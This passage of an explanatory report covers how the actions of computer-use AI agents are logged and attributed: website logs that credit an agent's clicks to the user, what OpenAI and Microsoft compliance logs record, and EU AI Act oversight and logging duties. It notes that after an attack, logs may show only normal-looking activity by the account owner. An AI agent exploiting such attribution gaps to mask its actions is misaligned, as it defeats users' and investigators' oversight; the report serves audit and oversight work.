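The website keeps its own records, but they may name the wrong actor. OpenAI warns that when an agent uses the user's account, sites may treat its clicks and form submissions as the user's. The calendar's history would then show that the user moved the whole series at 10:42, as if the user had clicked "all events."

Jones, Severi and colleagues warn in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) that other systems can't reliably distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. After an attack, the logs may contain only what looks like normal activity by the account's owner. This matters especially when someone disputes a payment or investigates a leaked file.

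An investigator can sometimes tell the agent's changes from the user's by matching timestamps in the website's log with those in the harness's log. This works only if both logs still exist and their clocks agree closely enough. Giving the agent a separate account is more dependable. If the user shares a calendar with that account, the site can log the agent's changes under the account's name, and the user can limit the agent's permissions.

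The signatures that ChatGPT's cloud browser attaches to its requests could also help identify the agent's changes, if the website stores the signature with each change. But when the user takes over the browser, their clicks pass through it too and would probably carry the same signature, so the site might attribute the user's actions to the agent.

### What current products record

According to OpenAI, companies' compliance logs for the withdrawn ChatGPT agent contained conversations with the agent but left out its individual actions, including its use of the virtual computer and its requests to apps.

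OpenAI's current logs cover more. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, as of November 2026, describes append-only logs, in which new entries don't replace old ones. Elastic, which makes log-analysis software, says these logs include requests to connected apps and their responses, Codex's tool calls, and runs by workspace agents, which organizations set up for their own staff. For workspace agents, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* also mentions events involving triggers, skills and memory.

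None of these descriptions mentions individual clicks or screenshots from the cloud browser. A company that needs those details can run a trial task and check whether the log includes them. The logs are available only to ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu workspaces, not to people with personal subscriptions.

In June 2026, Microsoft documented a much fuller record for computer use in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. An administrator can replay a run as a series of screenshots and see the type, time and coordinates of each action. The record also lists the websites, programs and credentials the agent used, and the account signed in to the machine. It includes a count of how often the agent turned to a person, but Microsoft doesn't list a separate entry for who approved each action. The screenshots show what appeared on the screen, which may differ from what the server saved.

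Administrators can limit what a replay exposes by leaving screenshots out of the detailed logs, though basic transcripts still include them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires human oversight and logging for high-risk uses of AI. Whether a use is high-risk depends mainly on what the system is for. An agent that reschedules a budget review wouldn't normally qualify, but one that an employer uses to screen job applications could.

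- Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.
- Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article doesn't specifically demand screenshots or a log of every click.
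- Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organizations using the system to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

The regulation as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026, as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, which include recruitment. It set August 2, 2027, for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, at the latest. The consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, shows the dates in force.

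Default settings may not keep records long enough for these duties. Microsoft deletes its detailed computer-use logs after seven days unless an administrator changes the setting, and OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for 30 days. An organization that relies on either for a high-risk use would have to extend the period or download the logs before they expire.
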